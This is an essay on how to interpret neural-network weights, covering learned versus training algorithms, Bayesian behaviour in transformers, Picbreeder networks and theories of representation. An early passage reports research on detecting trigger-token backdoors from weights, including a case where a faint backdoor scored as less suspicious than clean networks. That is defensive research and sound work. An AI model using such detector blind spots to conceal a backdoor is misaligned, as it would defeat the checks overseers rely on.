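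They next trained a language model to answer questions about a network, such as whether it has dead units or an unusually strong path through attention. They wanted to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular token. Many of the roughly 4,400 networks used for training had harmless oddities, but none had a backdoor. They then combined the answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score for each network.

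For the most common kind of backdoor, the language model gave a randomly chosen network with a backdoor a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time. Over a mixture of four kinds, it did so 81% of the time. Within the mixture, a simple statistic calculated from the attention weights did better than the language model on the kind of backdoor it suited, 93% to 89%. For the faintest kind, the statistic fell to 45%, below chance, while the language model reached 77%.

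A threshold that caught 94% of the common backdoors also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 1 network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be real. In the hardest case, the backdoor had barely changed the weights, and the network scored −56.5, slightly less suspicious than a typical clean network at −55.5. Kabra and colleagues say that the language model detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than its mechanism. Starting from the version that had learned to calculate outputs lowered overall detection from 81% to 73%, so learning to use the weights didn't help with judging them. The answers also concern whole networks, so even a reliable answer wouldn't give the meaning of any single weight.

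A false reading of weights is harder to notice when it comes with a fluent explanation. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, without special training or tools, all the weights of small image-recognition networks as text. Claude correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, and pointed to real patterns in the output weights that separate animals from vehicles.

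Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the group of vehicles in its new position, but it named the outputs in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It described the outputs for cars, ships and trucks as four-legged animals. When Ahmed scrambled the values within each weight array, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its stated confidence fell from 90% to 45%. Most of these results come from single runs, and following about 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. But the reordering shows that the correct names in the first test were weak evidence that Claude understood the weights.

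The opposite check changes the weights without changing what the network does. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such changes, including swapping two hidden units together with their connections. A language model that reads weights should give the same answers about the network before and after the swap. The ablation test passes this check automatically, because setting a weight to zero removes the same connection wherever the weight is stored.

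## When a transformer itself counts or updates beliefs

Gradient descent set all the transformer weights in the last two sections. With its weights fixed, a trained transformer runs a procedure on each text it processes, and that procedure can be counting or Bayesian updating. We call this procedure the *learned algorithm* to distinguish it from the *training algorithm*, which turns data into weights and then stops.

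A transformer trained by gradient descent can learn an algorithm that counts, so it doesn't fit neatly into one of the categories of counting, Bayesian updating and gradient descent. The counts are activations, and the weights only implement the procedure that computes them, so searching the weights for frequencies would be a mistake.

### The coin-flip test

Suppose someone trains a transformer on sequences of coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence, and then gives it four flips, three of them heads. The probability it assigns to heads on the next flip is a clue to the algorithm it learned.

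A pure counter predicts 3/4, or 0.75. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, which gives 4/6, or 0.667. Now take a Bayesian who knows that the bias is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. Three heads and a tail give odds of 5.44, so the probability that the bias is 0.7 is 0.845, and the prediction is

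0.845 × 0.7 + 0.155 × 0.3 = 0.638

One prompt isn't enough to identify the algorithm. For example, a Bayesian who knows that the bias is 0.276 or 0.724 also predicts 0.667. Several prompts separate the candidates much better:

| Observed | Counter | Uniform prior | Bias of 0.3 or 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 heads in 2 flips | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.638 |
| 3 heads in 4 flips | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.638 |
| 12 heads in 22 flips | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
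| 30 heads in 40 flips | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.700 |

With only two possible biases, the prediction depends only on how many more heads than tails there are, so it is the same for the first three rows. The counter and the uniform prior differ mainly on short sequences.

### What each prediction would imply about the weights

An attention head can predict 0.75 with simple weights. It attends equally to all four flips and copies 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so its output is the average of those values. These weights contain no information about which coins were common in training.

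For 0.667, the weights must also supply the two imaginary flips. One way to do this uses a marker at the start of the sequence. If its attention score is ln 2 higher than the score of each flip, it gets 2/6 of the attention and each flip gets 1/6. If the head copies 0.5 from the marker, the output is

3/6 + 2/6 × 0.5 = 0.667

Here the extra score of 0.69 determines the prior's strength, and the 0.5 is its mean. Gradient descent would have set both numbers, but it is still right to read them as a prior.

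The prediction of 0.638 needs a different calculation:

0.3 + 0.4 × σ(0.847 × (heads − tails))

The 0.847 is ln(7/3), the weight of evidence from one flip landing heads. Attention computes averages, so the network would also have to multiply by the number of flips to get the number of heads minus the number of tails. The input doesn't contain the 0.3 or the 0.7, so the weights must hold this information about the training coins in some form.

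These are only the simplest designs. A trained network could spread the same calculation over thousands of weights, and the outputs wouldn't show which weight does what.

### Why gradient descent can produce a Bayesian predictor

Among training sequences that begin with the same flips, a transformer gets the lowest cross-entropy by predicting the share that continue with heads. Gradient descent has no explicit prior over coins, but this share depends on how the biases of the training coins are distributed. After three heads and one tail, it is two thirds if the biases are uniformly distributed, and 63.8% if half are 0.3 and half are 0.7.

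In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give a general version of this argument. The predictor with the lowest expected cross-entropy is the Bayesian one whose prior is the distribution of tasks in training. They stress that the posterior is over the hidden task, such as the coin's bias, not over the network's weights. Each weight has a single value, unlike in a Bayesian neural network.

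The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular network gets anywhere near this optimum. Researchers have to measure that.

### Transformers that count

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain, usually with two or three symbols, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. A two-symbol chain is like having a separate biased coin for each symbol. If the current symbol is A, and B followed three of the four earlier As, counting gives B a probability of 0.75, while updating from a uniform prior gives 0.667.

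The networks had two layers of attention and no hidden units. They began by giving every symbol the same probability, then learned to use the frequencies of single symbols, and after a long plateau switched quickly to the frequencies of pairs. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Edelman and colleagues had worked out by hand a set of weights that counts pairs this way, and the trained networks' attention matched it. A network with one layer never learned the task.

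The attention patterns are strong evidence that the transformer counts, because they show where the counts come from. They are less informative about the prior. The weights worked out by hand give plain frequencies, whereas the Bayesian prediction adds 1 to each count, but the difference hardly matters in long sequences. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the study assumes unlimited training data and doesn't explore how robust the model is to changes in the prior.

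### Transformers compared with exact Bayesian predictions

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran an experiment similar to the coin-flip test. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They then tested both on the same sequences from coins of the first kind. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For two exact Bayesian predictors with the two training distributions as their priors, the difference was 2.290 bits. Both figures have a standard error of 0.015 bits. The transformers differed only in their training coins, so the weights had learned the prior from the data.

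In a harder task, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden coordinates that changed independently of each other. The code that assigned symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. Feder and Urbanke measured the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities:

| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 symbols (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian that knows there are pairs | 0.038 |
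| Eight-layer transformers | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.143 and 0.134 |

The Bayesian predictor that doesn't use the pairs counts which symbol follows which and adds 1 to every count. The two-layer transformers did slightly worse than this predictor, while the eight-layer ones almost matched the full Bayesian predictor. The eight-layer transformers also had more training, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

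Another test covered predictions of what follows a token the first time it appears in a sequence, when there are no earlier continuations to count. In one family of sources, all tokens share a preference for certain successors, so a Bayesian predictor can use what followed other tokens. In one setting, a predictor based only on how often each token had occurred did 0.211 bits worse than the exact Bayesian predictor, while the transformer did 0.012 bits worse. For a family without shared preferences, the transformer predicted almost uniformly, which is correct for those sources.

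Feder and Urbanke also made the Bayesian predictor fail. They trained a transformer on a 64-token vocabulary in which each token stood for a pair of independent coordinates under a fixed code, then shuffled the code without retraining. Counting which token follows which would still work, given a long enough sequence. But a Bayesian predictor whose prior allows only the original code should, in theory, have a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. This match is hard to explain if the transformer was simply counting transitions.

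Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers of about 2.7 million weights with exact posteriors in other tasks. In one, each of 20 inputs has a different output, assigned at random, and the network receives the pairs one at a time. The Bayesian prediction for a new input spreads the probability evenly over the unused outputs. The entropy of the transformer's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, differed from the Bayesian value by 0.003 bits on average. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments, so the transformer can't have memorised them. But a program that crosses off the used outputs and assigns equal probability to the rest would make the same predictions without a prior.

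A task with five hidden states that change over time is harder because the network has to update the probability of each state after every observation. The transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits for sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits for sequences of 50. A network of the same size without attention was off by about 0.4 bits at both lengths. Another transformer of about the same size, which wasn't optimised for this task, was off by 0.049 bits, so getting an error near zero depends on the details of the model.

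Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, found a case where training doesn't reach the Bayesian optimum. Half of their sequences came from a rule that shifts every number by the same amount, wrapping round at 16, and the other half from an arbitrary one-to-one assignment. The first pair always fits some shift. Under an arbitrary assignment, the second pair has a 1 in 15 chance of fitting the same shift, so after two matching pairs the probability of the shift rule is 15/16, and after three it is 0.995.

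With ordinary numbers as tokens, the transformer's entropy was off by 0.12 bits. When each sequence used new symbols for the numbers and gave their order in a header, the error was 1.28 bits, and making the model over 100 times larger didn't help. Relabelling doesn't affect Bayes' rule, so the best possible predictor was Bayesian in both cases, but gradient descent came close to it only with ordinary numbers. The difficulty seems to be combining arithmetic with changing labels. The transformer had no trouble when the new labels stayed the same across sequences, or when the labels changed but the rule only swapped symbols in pairs.

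### Large language models

Nobody knows the prior that would correspond to a large language model's training text, so there is no exact posterior to compare it with. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. If a model generates some flips itself, its average prediction shouldn't change, because it has learned nothing new about the coin. With a uniform prior, the prediction after three heads in four flips is 0.667. It rises to 5/7 if the next flip is heads and falls to 4/7 if it is tails, and the average is still

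0.667 × 5/7 + 0.333 × 4/7 = 0.667

Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 coin flips, then had them generate 25 or 100 more. When generating 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The models left that range more often when generating 100. Most also failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn from their input in a Bayesian way.

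The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than they look because small errors accumulate, as Falck and colleagues point out. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong on each flip, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 flips. Passing the test would also be weak evidence, because a pure counter passes too (0.75 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.75).

Results from 2026 are mixed as well. *BayesBench* (2026) gives language models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and compares their predictions with those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. The predictions usually move in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. But small models' predictions often stay too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often go too far towards 0 or 1. Dalal and colleagues found that leading language models were roughly Bayesian on the researchers' own tasks, but with errors about 55 times as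 large as those of a small transformer trained for the purpose. They call this figure directional rather than exact, partly because they could see only the models' most probable answers.

### Whether "Bayesian" rules anything out

Even the overconfident models can be described as Bayesian. A prediction of 0.99 after 75 heads in 100 flips is correct for someone who knows that every coin has a bias of either 0.01 or 0.99. After three heads in four flips, a Beta(a, a) prior can give any prediction between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on a. The pure counter's prediction of 0.75 is the limit as a approaches zero.

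Falck and colleagues cite a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that generalizes this point. If a predictor's probabilities for whole sequences don't depend on the order of the flips, then under mild conditions the predictor is Bayesian with some prior over coins. If the hypotheses don't have to be coins, any predictor is Bayesian with a prior that gives probability 1 to the hypothesis "the data follow this predictor's probabilities". So knowing only that a model is Bayesian tells us almost nothing about how its weights work.

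The claim that a transformer updates beliefs can be tested if the prior is fixed beforehand. Feder and Urbanke took the prior from the training data and calculated how the transformer should behave in situations that didn't occur in training, including one in which it should do badly. This makes their results more convincing than a good fit found afterwards, but they caution that agreement in loss doesn't show that the network computes a posterior.

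Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, estimate the prior from the model instead. They let a transformer generate many long sequences of flips from an empty prompt and record the share of heads in each. If the model's prior allowed only biases of 0.276 and 0.724, the shares would cluster around those two values, whereas a uniform prior would spread them evenly. A single prediction of 0.667 is consistent with either prior. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, the distribution of shares was close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, it was close to the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28).

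The prior recovered from a transformer can differ from the distribution of tasks in its training. Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers to fit straight-line relationships on a limited set of tasks drawn from a broader distribution. With 8 tasks, the model's prior matched those 8. With many more tasks, its posterior moved towards the one for the broader distribution, even though a Bayes-optimal model would consider only the tasks in the set. With 32 tasks, its posterior came close to the one for the broader distribution early in training, then shifted back towards the one for the 32 tasks. The right description of the learned algorithm can therefore depend on when training stopped.

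On unfamiliar inputs, the posterior of the model with 8 tasks matched neither description. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether this model really differs from both or whether the assumptions behind their method fail there.

### Evidence from inside the model

A Bayesian quantity found among the activations may have a simpler description. Agarwal and colleagues found that in the task with 20 inputs, some of the attention outputs lie along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior. For a new input, that entropy depends only on how many outputs are already used, so the curve could just as well represent a count of used outputs.

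Intervening on the weights can test a Bayesian description further, because the description predicts what should happen when one part of the calculation changes. In the design with the start marker, raising the marker's extra score from ln 2 to ln 4 should double the number of imaginary flips from two to four. The predictions should then be 0.667 for 2 heads in 2 flips, 0.625 for 3 in 4, and 0.538 for 12 in 22. If this one change produced all three results, we could reasonably say that the score stores the strength of the prior. If the predictions changed in some other way, that interpretation would be wrong, even though the original outputs were perfectly Bayesian.

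In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) intervened on activations in 45 transformers with 4,051 weights each. The training data were groups of three symbols in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. The cause is plus or minus with equal probability, and each effect matches it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. When this probability is 0.7, one plus effect adds 0.847 to the log-odds that the cause is plus. Two plus effects make a plus cause 84.5% probable, and one effect of each kind leaves the probability at 50%.

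Each context had its own symbols. In one context, Mohammadpour and Franke kept the network from learning to predict the cause after both effects, so it had to generalise from the other contexts. Its predictions in these cases were about ten times as far from the exact Bayesian ones as its predictions overall, but still much closer than a random baseline. After attention had combined the symbols, a direction in the residual stream showed whether the evidence favoured plus or minus, and the final normalization turned this into an approximate posterior. When they changed these internal representations, the later predictions shifted in line with Bayes' rule. This is much better evidence than matching outputs, although it comes from networks far smaller than any practical language model.

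Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention collects the relevant counts, while the hidden units learn a prior-dependent rule for turning those counts into a prediction. They present this as a design to test. One test would be to take the transformer trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, freeze its attention weights, and retrain only its hidden units on coins with uniformly distributed biases. If the suggestion is right, the retrained model should match the Bayesian predictions for the uniform prior. If it can't, the attention weights must also have depended on the old prior, and it would be a mistake to interpret them as only counting.

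## Whether the algorithm itself fixes the meaning

Gradient descent can produce one transformer that counts and another that updates beliefs, so knowing the training algorithm isn't enough to tell what the weights do. The algorithm could still matter, because two algorithms might produce the same behaviour with weights that have to be interpreted differently. Testing this requires networks that give identical outputs but were produced by different algorithms.

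### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures between 2008 and about 2016. Each picture came from its own small network, which received a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returned a colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next 15 by randomly changing weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Nobody set a target, and visitors could continue from each other's pictures, which in one case led to a picture of a skull.

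Kumar and colleagues wanted a second network that drew the same skull but had learned it by gradient descent. The evolved network has connections that skip across layers, so to match the architectures they converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same calculation, adding units that pass a value on unchanged. They gave this architecture random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the colours of all 65,536 pixels, and the skull it learned to draw looks identical to the evolved one.

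Changing one weight and redrawing the picture shows the weight's effect on every input at once, which is impossible with a language model. In the evolved skull, one weight changes how wide the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink. In an evolved apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the gradient-trained skull, changing a weight produces distortions with no obvious name that almost always break the symmetry. Some weights in the gradient-trained apple change its size, but they also change the stem.

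As a much smaller example of how this can happen, suppose two networks both return the absolute value of a number x. The shared network computes |x| in one unit and multiplies the result by a weight w. The split network has one unit for positive inputs, with weight a, and one for negative inputs, with weight b. All three weights are 1.

| | Output for x = −1 | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Either network, unchanged | 1 | 1 |
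| Shared network, w raised to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Split network, a raised to 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The weight w controls both sides, while a controls only the right side. Nobody could learn this from the outputs of the intact networks.

The Picbreeder sweeps answer only one of the three questions about meaning, the one about effects. They don't show that one of the evolved network's weights represents a mouth, because the network received only coordinates and viewers supplied the word "mouth".

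### Other explanations for the difference

The comparison covers only three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and the sweeps shown may not be typical. Kumar and colleagues picked sweeps that showed both kinds of network at their best while trying to stay representative, and they published all the others. They also checked whether the gradient-trained skull might be just as orderly along directions that don't line up with single weights. Principal component analysis made its units look only slightly tidier. When they changed weights along random directions, the evolved skull kept its symmetry and the gradient-trained one still didn't. The difference therefore probably doesn't come from the choice of coordinates.

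The number of connections is harder to rule out as an explanation. The two networks share an architecture, but the evolved one uses only the connections that NEAT gave it, and the conversion fills the rest of each matrix with zeros. Gradient descent could adjust every weight. Sparse transformers are easier to read than dense ones, so some of the evolved network's tidiness may come from sparsity. Kumar and colleagues couldn't settle this by training the original sparse wiring, because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts.

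Another difference is that people selected the Picbreeder networks. Visitors chose among networks whose weights had just changed at random, so a network that drew a mess after most such changes would have left few descendants. Selection therefore favoured networks that still drew coherent images when their weights changed, which is roughly what the sweeps measure. Gradient descent never rewarded a network for what it would draw with altered weights.

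NEAT alone also doesn't seem to produce tidy networks. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people involved. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning also matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later networks built on it.

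*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The models also chose among 15 pictures, for 20 rounds per session. They had no target image, although their instructions asked for pictures of familiar objects. One lineage ended in a skull cruder than the human one. Earle and colleagues added values between −1 and 1 to each of its weights in turn. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no weight had a clean label such as "mouth opening". Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) therefore ranks this skull between the gradient-trained one and the human one.

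So orderly weights may not require human taste, though weights with names might. The evidence comes from one skull, however, and Earle and colleagues acknowledge two confounds: they compared evolution with gradient descent on a fixed architecture, and the skull pictures differed.

### Changing the loss instead of the algorithm

A cleaner test keeps gradient descent and changes what it minimises. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly under an extra penalty. A second network, called an autoencoder, takes each hidden unit's activations over the whole picture, squeezes them through a layer of only two numbers, and tries to reconstruct them. The butterfly network's loss is

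loss = error in the picture + λ × error in the reconstruction

With the penalty, the network can get a low loss only by drawing the butterfly with units whose activations follow simple patterns. The units had irregular, finely detailed patterns without the penalty, and more of them were symmetrical with it. In another version, the autoencoder compressed each layer's activations at one pixel, and many units emphasised the butterfly's outline.

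The results varied with the random starting weights, and both penalised networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The penalty directly rewards regular activations, so they are less remarkable here than in Picbreeder. Regular activations also don't guarantee that each weight has an effect one can name. But the experiment is good evidence that gradient descent doesn't always produce disorder.

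The meaning of the weights also depends on how long training lasts. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97. In one run, it solved at least 99% of the training problems within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000, a delay in generalisation that researchers call grokking. Over the same period, the units' responses gradually became regular. The algorithm, data and architecture were the same at 1,000 steps and at 79,000, but the weights had different functions.

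With a version of the autoencoder penalty that acts on attention, the median time to generalise fell from 98,000 steps to 8,000. After 10,000 steps, the transformers trained with and without the penalty would probably have very different weights, although gradient descent had trained both.

Evidence that large language models resemble the gradient-trained skull is indirect. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that the model had separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that the procedures had merged or that each had improved, but we can't tell which from the outputs.

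### Axes that the optimizer favours

"Gradient descent" covers several procedures that differ in how they turn a gradient into a step. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up to the Picbreeder comparison, scaled the whole gradient to a length of 1 before each update, as Kumar and colleagues did, and found qualitatively the same results without this scaling. It used Adam, long the standard optimizer for transformers, to compute the updates, and the details of Adam do matter.

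Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 4 and the step size is 0.1, plain gradient descent changes them by −0.3 and −0.4, while Adam's first step changes both by −0.1.

If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis points along the gradient, the gradients become 5 and 0. Plain gradient descent changes the first coordinate by −0.5, which is the same movement as before. Adam changes it by −0.1, which in the original coordinates is a movement of −0.06 and −0.08 instead of −0.1 and −0.1. So Adam's update depends on which coordinates the weights are stored in, even when the architecture doesn't favor any particular coordinates.

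Nothing in the design of a transformer's residual stream favours one coordinate over another. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that a few coordinates in trained transformers had far larger activations than random directions did. The researchers ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as the cause, and tentatively attributed the effect to the Adam optimizer.

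Later work supports them. In *From Attention to Activation* (2025), Kaul, Ma and colleagues applied Adam's rescaling in randomly rotated coordinates, so that it no longer favoured the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Combined with a change to softmax, this lowered the activations' kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are, from 1,657 to 3.1, close to a bell curve's 3. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights using Muon, an optimizer that processes each matrix as a whole. The kurtosis of the model's activations exceeded that of a bell curve by only 0.04, compared with about 1,819 for standard models. They also changed the normalization and the embedding layer, so the improvement isn't due to Muon alone.

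These results are better evidence than Picbreeder that the algorithm itself affects the weights, because the models being compared have much more in common. But a coordinate can have huge activations without standing for any feature that a person could describe. Knowing that a model was trained with Adam is a reason to examine single coordinates of the stream and not treat them as interchangeable with random directions. It doesn't help us work out what a particular coordinate does.

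### Separately trained models that agree

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models with different architectures, objectives and data are becoming more alike because they all learn from the same world. We would have no reason to expect this if the algorithm alone fixed the meaning. They gave captions to language models and the matching images to vision models, then checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. The language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

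The translation between text encoders described earlier, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, supports the same conclusion. The method learned to translate without being given both encoders' vectors for any text, so it had to rely on structure that the two sets of vectors share.

The amount of agreement between models depends on how one measures it. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. The highest score in the comparison of language and vision models was about 16%, far above chance but far from complete agreement.

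Large models can also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. If researchers compare every layer of one 12-layer model with every layer of another 12-layer model and report the best match, they choose from 144 pairs. With 48 layers in each, they choose from 2,304, so the best score will tend to be higher even if the models have nothing in common.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić correct for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They shuffle the items so that captions no longer belong to their images, measure how high the scores get by chance, and adjust the real scores accordingly. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. A reader can therefore have some confidence that two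 texts that are neighbours in one model will also be neighbours in another good model, but much less confidence that the distance between them will be the same.

The remaining agreement is evidence that the data determine part of what the vectors represent. It is weak evidence about the algorithm, because all of these models were trained by gradient descent. Comparing word2vec with vectors calculated from PMI is a more direct test, because word2vec uses gradient descent and PMI is calculated from counts. The two methods recovered much, but not all, of the same structure from the same corpus.

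None of this applies to single weights. Two models can give every vector the same neighbours while their weights have nothing in common, just as the two skulls match at every pixel.

### Weights that an agent wrote

Some recent networks were not trained at all. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, an AI agent writes the weights of small transformers in code. It receives a task, a starting file and a fixed program that measures accuracy, and the rules forbid any kind of fitting. The agent revises the weights after seeing the accuracy of each attempt.

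With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. Ordinary language was harder. The agent's best network for judging sentiment detects 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses positive ones after a negation. Its networks for recognising paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer.

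One of the networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which has the same greatest common divisor. Starting from (12, 18), this gives (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. The network needs only three units, repeated 1,000 times. One way to build them, with every negative sum replaced by zero, is:

p = A − B, q = B − A, r = B

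|A − B| = p + q, and min(A, B) = r − q

In this version, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and we can say exactly what each one is for. For example, the weight of −1 from B to p subtracts the second number from the first.

To check that the agent's networks were understandable, the researchers had Opus describe each one in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rebuilt the network from the description alone. On the algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network was again 100% accurate. On average, the rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks rebuilt without a description. The descriptions captured the method but not the exact weights, since different sets of weights can carry out the same method.

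Writing weights directly doesn't guarantee they'll be easy to read. The smallest fully accurate network for an algorithmic task had a median of 166 weights when Opus wrote it, but 100,000 when the smaller model Haiku 5.5 did. The agents were asked for structure that people could understand, but they differed in how well they produced it.

### Two identical files

In all the comparisons so far, the weights were different. The strong claim about algorithms needs a stricter test, in which the same weights have two different histories. Suppose that gradient descent happened to arrive at exactly the weights the agent wrote for its divisor network, so that the two files were identical.

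Each weight has the same effect in both files. Setting the −1 weight from B to p to zero makes the same answers wrong in each, and any other method that uses only the weights and some test inputs must also give the same result for both. Knowing the algorithm helps someone find out what a weight does only by suggesting where to look.

What a weight estimates, however, does depend on how it was produced. The researchers reran the agent's code on altered task data and got the same weights, so those weights can't be estimates of anything in the data. By contrast, if a program got the value 0.2 by counting "river" among the neighbours of "bank", the number is evidence about a corpus, and one can calculate its standard error. The same value typed in as a guess would produce the same predictions, but it would be evidence only of the guess.

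What a weight represents in the world depends on one's theory of representation. Some philosophers hold that a state's content, or what it represents, depends on its history. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), argued that an internal state represents what it has the function of indicating. Learning can give it that function by letting the state control behaviour because of what it indicates. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), also bases content on historical functions, but she focuses on the systems that use the state. On her account, the state's content is the condition that explains why those systems succeeded in the past.

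Suppose a unit in a trained network responds to white surfaces in photographs. Gradient descent strengthened the unit's connections because they helped to recognise snow. In an identical network, someone set the same connections by hand to detect anything white. Both units respond to a white beach. A history-based theory can count this response as a mistake in the trained network and as correct in the handwritten one.

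Under a use-based theory, a unit's content depends on what makes the unit respond and what the system does with the response. If both networks run in the same software, both factors are the same, so the two units must have the same content, and either both misrepresent the beach or neither does.

Theories based on training history and theories based on use each have a well-known difficulty. If every white surface in the training photographs was snow, the training history fits "snow" and "white surface" equally well, and it isn't obvious why the unit should mean one rather than the other. A use-based theory that considers only what happens inside the system is open to Wentworth's argument about labels, because the same internal structure could describe a different subject. The theory therefore has to include the system's connections to the outside world, but then the same file could mean one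 thing in a weather station and another in a paint factory.

Even on a history-based theory, the algorithm alone doesn't fix the meaning. The trained unit is connected with snow because the photographs showed snow and the loss rewarded recognising it. The same algorithm with different photographs would have given the unit a different function. These theories are also about states such as activations. A weight helps determine what a unit responds to, but it doesn't follow that the weight has a content of its own.

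### Whether language models refer to anything

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply a history-based theory to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They ask how the vectors in a model trained only on text could refer to anything outside the text. They distinguish reference from four other things people call grounding. One of these is having senses and a body, which they think is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

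Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states carry information about the world because the people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world. To mean something about the world, the states must also have the function of carrying that information, and predicting the next token doesn't obviously give them that function. They argue that fine-tuning on human ratings can, since raters judge answers partly on whether the answers are true. A model could then be wrong about the world as well as about which text comes next.

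This claim is about what a model's states and outputs represent, and it does not settle what effects single weights have. It implies that an identical file of weights produced by a random number generator would refer to nothing, even if it gave the same answers. The argument also depends on what the ratings reward. If raters often prefer answers that merely sound right, the fine-tuned states may have acquired the function of pleasing raters instead.

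*Vector Theory* takes a different view of reference, that a word's meaning in a model is its position. "Justice" gets its meaning from its position relative to "fairness", "law" and "revenge", and its meaning changes whenever their vectors do. The essay attributes these positions mainly to the data. If "Iranian" ends up near "conflict" and "sanctions", for instance, that is because of the corpus, not an engineer's choice. This view of reference resembles a use-based theory restricted to relations inside the model, so it has the same difficulty with labels.

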